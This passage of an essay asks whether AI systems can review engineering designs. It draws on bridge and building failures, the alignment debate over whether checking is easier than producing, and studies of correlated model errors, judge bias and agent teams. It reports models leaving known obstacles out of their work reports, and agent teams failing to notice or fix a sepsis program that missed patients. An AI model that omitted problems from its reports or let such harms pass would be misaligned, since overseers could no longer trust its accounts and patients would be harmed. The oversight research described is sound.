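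But the claim depends on the list of loads, which is never complete. In the earlier cases, a complete list would have had to include plasterboard on the Hyatt walkways, a repaving crew's gravel in Minneapolis, and workers tightening two rods in Miami. A theorem about the model cannot show that the list is complete, because that depends on what can happen in the world. The model can also be wrong. In 1938 an engineer could have correctly proved that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would resist a steady wind of 120 miles per hour, but the bridge would still have fallen in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

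A mathematician doesn't face this difficulty, because a theorem is only about the equations in it. With a structural proof, the reviewer would no longer have to check the arithmetic but would still have to check the list and the model, which is where the reviewers at Tacoma and Hartford went wrong.

### Is checking easier than producing?

AI safety researchers disagree about a general form of this problem. If checking work is much easier than doing it, people can hand difficult tasks to AI systems and inspect the results. Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, thinks checking is easier in almost every field. Many everyday tasks fit this pattern. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that a crossword takes far longer to solve than to check, and that a team may need years to build a website like Instagram, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.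 Christiano adds that a reviewer need not find every flaw alone, because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody reports it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, explains his disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that most of the things he has bought for his house are worse than they should be in ways he never noticed, because he did not know what to look for. Makers have no reason to fix faults that buyers can't see, so he thinks someone who delegates work they don't understand will also get work with hidden faults. A reader objected that his own research into popular products mostly turns up good features he had not known about, and that a buyer needs only a good purchase, not a perfect one.

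Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a stronger position in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that people in the thirteenth century could have studied a correct design for an air conditioner without seeing why the air comes out cold, because they did not know the physics it relies on. He argues that people can't tell whether the consequences will be good by inspecting the output of an AI much more capable than they are. If they could foresee all the effects of its plan, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field.

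Some of the disasters support Christiano's view, because checking the structures would have taken far less work than designing them, once the reviewer knew where to look. The Sleipner design used a model of 23,000 elements, but one multiplication would have shown that the shear force was wrong. One division would have exposed the error in the Minneapolis gusset plates. In Miami, anyone who compared FIGG's two forces with the angle of the member could have seen that they did not match.

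Wentworth's case depends on that condition, and the Hyatt, Hartford, Eindhoven and Tacoma failures mostly support him. The arithmetic for the Hyatt connection takes a few lines, but Duncan looked at the rods and not at the beam. Sleipner partly supports him too, because the relevant check was one of thousands possible. Reviewing a design is largely choosing which questions to ask, and a reviewer needs much of the designer's knowledge to choose well.

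The Citicorp Center is a problem for Christiano's further point about reported flaws. LeMessurier reported a flaw there in 1978, but the first published recalculation suggesting that diagonal winds were not the danger appeared in 2019. Secrecy caused much of that delay, but even the recalculation did not fully settle the question. In most of the other cases, investigators confirmed the flaw within a year or two, as Christiano would expect, though often only once they had wreckage to examine.

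None of the disasters tests Yudkowsky's argument directly. Tacoma comes closest, since reviewers had the full design and could not foresee what the wind would do to it. But its designer, Moisseiff, could not foresee this either, whereas the maker of the air conditioner knows what it will do. None of the designers tried to hide a flaw from the reviewers, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most. He also complains that AI developers look for faults less diligently than engineers "double-checking an ordinary bridge". The $61,000 review in Miami suggests that engineers check bridges less carefully than he supposes.

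Christiano's side suggests a practical response to work that is hard to check: send it back and ask for something simpler. A reviewer of computer code can do this when one passage is obscure, but a reviewer of the unexplained roof would have to send back the whole design, and the owner would lose whatever the search had gained. Chip makers would not accept that, because they want the performance and can test the result. The owners of Sleipner accepted something like it after the sinking, when they had the replacement platform designed by hand.

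## Using AI systems as reviewers

An AI system can do a routine calculation for every part of a structure at little extra cost, which would help in cases where nobody did the calculation. The main trusses of the I-35W bridge had 112 joints, and one division at each would have exposed the thin gusset plates. In Miami the reviewer said the fee did not cover checking the joints, but an AI system could check every joint at every stage of construction for little more than the price of computing. It could also recalculate after each revision, even one the designer considers minor. That would have covered the switch to bolts at the Citicorp Center and the addition of a second rod at the Hyatt.

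Other failures would have been harder for an AI reviewer to prevent. A technician noticed the Hyatt's second rod, but he asked the man who had designed the connection about it. An AI reviewer that reported to the same man might have got the same answer. At Tacoma, a system that checked every girder against a steady wind load would have approved all of them.

### What cities have measured

Several cities are trying out AI on permit applications. Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a 2025 test of a commercial tool on applications for small homes such as townhouses. The tool uses AI to turn the plans into structured data, then applies fixed rules to the data. It is meant to let applicants correct their mistakes before city staff carry out the usual review.

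In the first part of the test, the city looked at 29 applications that staff had already screened for missing documents and information. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting them, and the 34 checks set up for the test covered 55 of those reasons. The tool found 48 of the 55, or 87 percent. It was not set up to look for the other 35, so it found 53 percent of all the reasons staff had recorded.

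It also asked for a land survey in four cases where staff had not. One of these projects was on a steep site, which normally requires a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Staff consulted the city's geotechnical team and waived the requirement.

The second part of the test is closer to design review. Staff reviewed 57 applications for compliance with zoning and building rules and then looked at the tool's results, which covered 1,262 checks. The tool's results matched the staff's final decisions on 91.7 percent of the checks. In 6.4 percent, the tool passed something staff wanted corrected, and in 1.9 percent it flagged something staff accepted.

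The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (2026) summarises this result as 92 percent accuracy, but that is not a detection rate. The 6.4 percent is a share of all the checks, most of which may have concerned plans with nothing wrong. To find the share of violations that the tool caught, one also needs to know how many there were:

detection rate = 1 − 6.4% / share of checks where staff required a correction.

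The city's main findings do not give that share, so the table uses three assumed values. The last column shows how a useless tool that passed everything would have scored.

| Share of checks needing correction | Violations the tool caught | Agreement if a tool passed everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 40% | 84% | 60% |

If violations were rare, the tool missed most of them and did barely better than one that never flagged a violation. All these figures measure the tool against the staff's decisions, so an error that both missed counts as a success. The company also adjusted its checks during the test, which is reasonable in a pilot but makes the result harder to apply to new plans.

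Seattle recommended a larger trial limited to the check for missing documents, because it was unclear how much of the building code a computer could assess, even for simple houses. The city estimated that the tool as tested would cut the median time to pass this first screening from 54.5 days to 29 if applicants fixed everything it flagged. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reported that Seattle was not ready to adopt the tool fully and was still looking into funding. Toronto is running a similar pilot and plans to assess its effect on application quality and review times.

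None of this measures how well an AI system would check the forces in a truss or the strength of a joint. A city could measure that by planting errors in structural calculations, as Stewart and Melchers did for human checkers, and leaving a load out of some calculations.

### The engineer's seal

Licensing rules apply to engineers whatever tools they use. American states generally let engineers seal only work that they did themselves or closely supervised, a standard known as responsible charge. An engineer who blamed an AI system for a missed error would be arguing much as Gillum did when he blamed the Hyatt's fabricator and lost. The Missouri court did not consider software, however.

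Rules on who may act as an outside reviewer are also written for people. An AI system cannot hold the engineering licence that Florida required or sit the German examination, although a qualified reviewer could use AI.

Supervising such a system is harder than signing for its work. An engineer can't repeat all of a junior colleague's calculations either, but learns over time which kinds of work the colleague gets wrong. The engineer would have to learn this again for a new AI model, perhaps by trying it on old projects with known errors.

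### Reading drawings

Much of a design reaches the reviewer as drawings, and visual tasks remain a weak point for AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from all 18 models, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

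These figures overstate how often models misread an ordinary picture, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong. The inconsistency still matters for review, since a large building has thousands of details to read. The same five models scored 100 percent when one correct answer in several tries counted as success, so an engineer could run a drawing through a model several times and check any detail it read differently between runs. This would not catch a detail that the model misread the same way each time.

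Models can also overlook a decisive detail. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at tasks that call for intuitive judgements about images. Errors in perception accounted for 53 percent of the failures and errors in abstract reasoning for only 5 percent. The most common single cause, at 21 percent, was missing a decisive visual cue.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) describes a more worrying error for a design reviewer, in which a model reports what it expects to see. Asked to copy a misspelled word from an image, a model may give the correct spelling. The examples come from failures shared by four leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and do not show how often this happens. The equivalent error on a structural drawing would be to report a normal arrangement of steel where the designer had drawn an abnormal one. The short bar in Sleipner's tricell corners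 and the half-inch plates in Minneapolis were unusual details where a reader might have expected something stronger.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by giving the AI system the computer model behind the drawings, which contains each plate's thickness as a number. That works for new designs, but older buildings under renovation may have only scanned paper drawings, and some have none, as the engineers in Munich found.

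A reviewer may also miss a problem because a report leaves it out. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's own safety tests, states that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file, out of reports on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

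In a design review, such an omission could be as serious as leaving the unchecked joints out of the Miami bridge's certificate. An owner could require an AI reviewer to list every part of the structure with the calculation and file it used for each. A simple program could then compare the list with the index of drawings and flag any gaps, so the owner would not have to rely on the AI model to report them.

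### When one model designs and another reviews

If an AI system produces a design, a second copy of the same model is a poor choice of reviewer. Both copies learned from the same data, so the check would be closer to a self-check than to an independent review. A model from another company may also miss the errors, because two studies from 2025 found that different models often make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did.

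*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

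Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

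The rate of identical wrong answers is useful for judging a review in which the second model works out its own answer. If the two models reach different wrong answers, the disagreement itself tells the engineer to look. An error gets through only if both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the reviewing model is also wrong on half of the questions that the designing model gets wrong. At the Helm rate, 30 percent of the designing model's errors would get through:

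0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30.

If the models chose among the wrong answers at random, only 17 percent would get through. A structural calculation has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so two models would rarely reach the same wrong answer by chance. They could still both reach it by misreading a clause of the code in the same way.

More often, a reviewer reads the finished work and decides whether it is right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of checking. Nine models, without an answer key, judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The researchers then compared each judge's marks with how similar the judge was to the model it was marking.

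They needed a measure of similarity that was not just a measure of skill. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An earlier measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave to each answer. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

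All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One large Alibaba model marked 71 percent of a smaller Alibaba model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a Meta model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the Meta model got 51 percent correct and the smaller Alibaba model got 41 percent.

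Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Harder questions explained little of this similarity. The finding supports Kim's, but the two are not fully independent because both studies used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also studied models much weaker than those available in late 2026. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

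An engineer checking an AI design would do better to use a different kind of check than to ask another company's model for its opinion. The reviewing model could, for example, run an established finite element program and confirm that the forces balance the loads. Neither result depends on what the designing and reviewing models learned in training, though someone must still supply the right loads.

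### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor. A structural review could be divided the same way, with one agent for each part of the building. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in such teams can overlook dangers that a single agent would deal with.

In the clearest experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to decide whether to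 exceed the cost limit or miss more sepsis cases than the target allowed.

One agent working alone usually put more weight on catching sepsis. A team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers caught far fewer cases with some models. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. With two less capable models, the difference was 5 points or less.

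In the Mythos Preview teams, agents were less likely than an agent working alone to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. Those that noticed were also less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. Across all five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

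Another AI model labelled these behaviours. It was told how each run had ended, which may have influenced the labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, the teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. All the agents were Claude models.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, just as three review stamps had not helped at the Hyatt.

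The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more often.

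In a design review, one agent or person should likewise be responsible for tracing each force to the ground, including across the boundaries between parts that other agents check. The safety lead in the experiment could rewrite the work, but a design reviewer who did that would be checking their own changes. An owner could instead give the lead the power to withhold approval, though the researchers did not test that arrangement.

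### Whether people look less carefully

An AI check may also change how carefully people do their own. In Seattle's test, reviewers commented on 86 of the tool's 1,262 results, and the city counted the rest as agreement. But the reviewers' final decisions differed from the tool's on about 105 checks, so on at least 19 of these they disagreed without commenting. This suggests that counting silence as agreement overstates how often reviewers agree with the tool.

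The test could not show whether the tool made reviewers less careful, because they did their own review before looking at its results. One reviewer thought it would make them more careful, by dealing with minor corrections and leaving more time for complicated ones.

Research in other fields suggests that reviewers may rely too much on an AI system's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias when it involves any computer. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid tended to miss events it did not flag, and did worse at monitoring than those without it. Some also followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported that even very experienced radiologists judged mammograms less accurately when given a wrong rating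 that they believed came from an AI system.

Neither group studied engineers, but engineers may defer in a similar way. The engineers who used the statistical plan in Savoie and Frey's catapult experiment seem to have done so.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a human reviewer finds 70 percent of the errors in a design when working alone, but only 30 percent of the remaining errors after an AI system has approved it. The middle column assumes a careful human still finds 70 percent of the remaining errors, which would be true if the human and the AI system missed errors independently.

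| Errors the AI system finds | Found by both checks if the human stays careful | Found by both checks if the human relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 65% |
| 80% | 94% | 86% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 96.5% |

With these numbers, adding the AI system improves the review only if it finds more than 57 percent of the errors. A weaker system would make the review worse than the human's alone. The threshold is higher if the human catches less than 30 percent of the errors the AI system misses, perhaps because both tend to miss the same ones.

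An owner can reduce the risk by having the human reviewer record their findings before seeing the AI system's, as Seattle's staff did. In regular use, however, Seattle's applicants would run the tool first, and staff would know that the plans they received might already have passed it. The city could measure how this knowledge affects reviews by planting a few errors in test applications and telling only some reviewers, chosen at random, that the tool had approved those applications.
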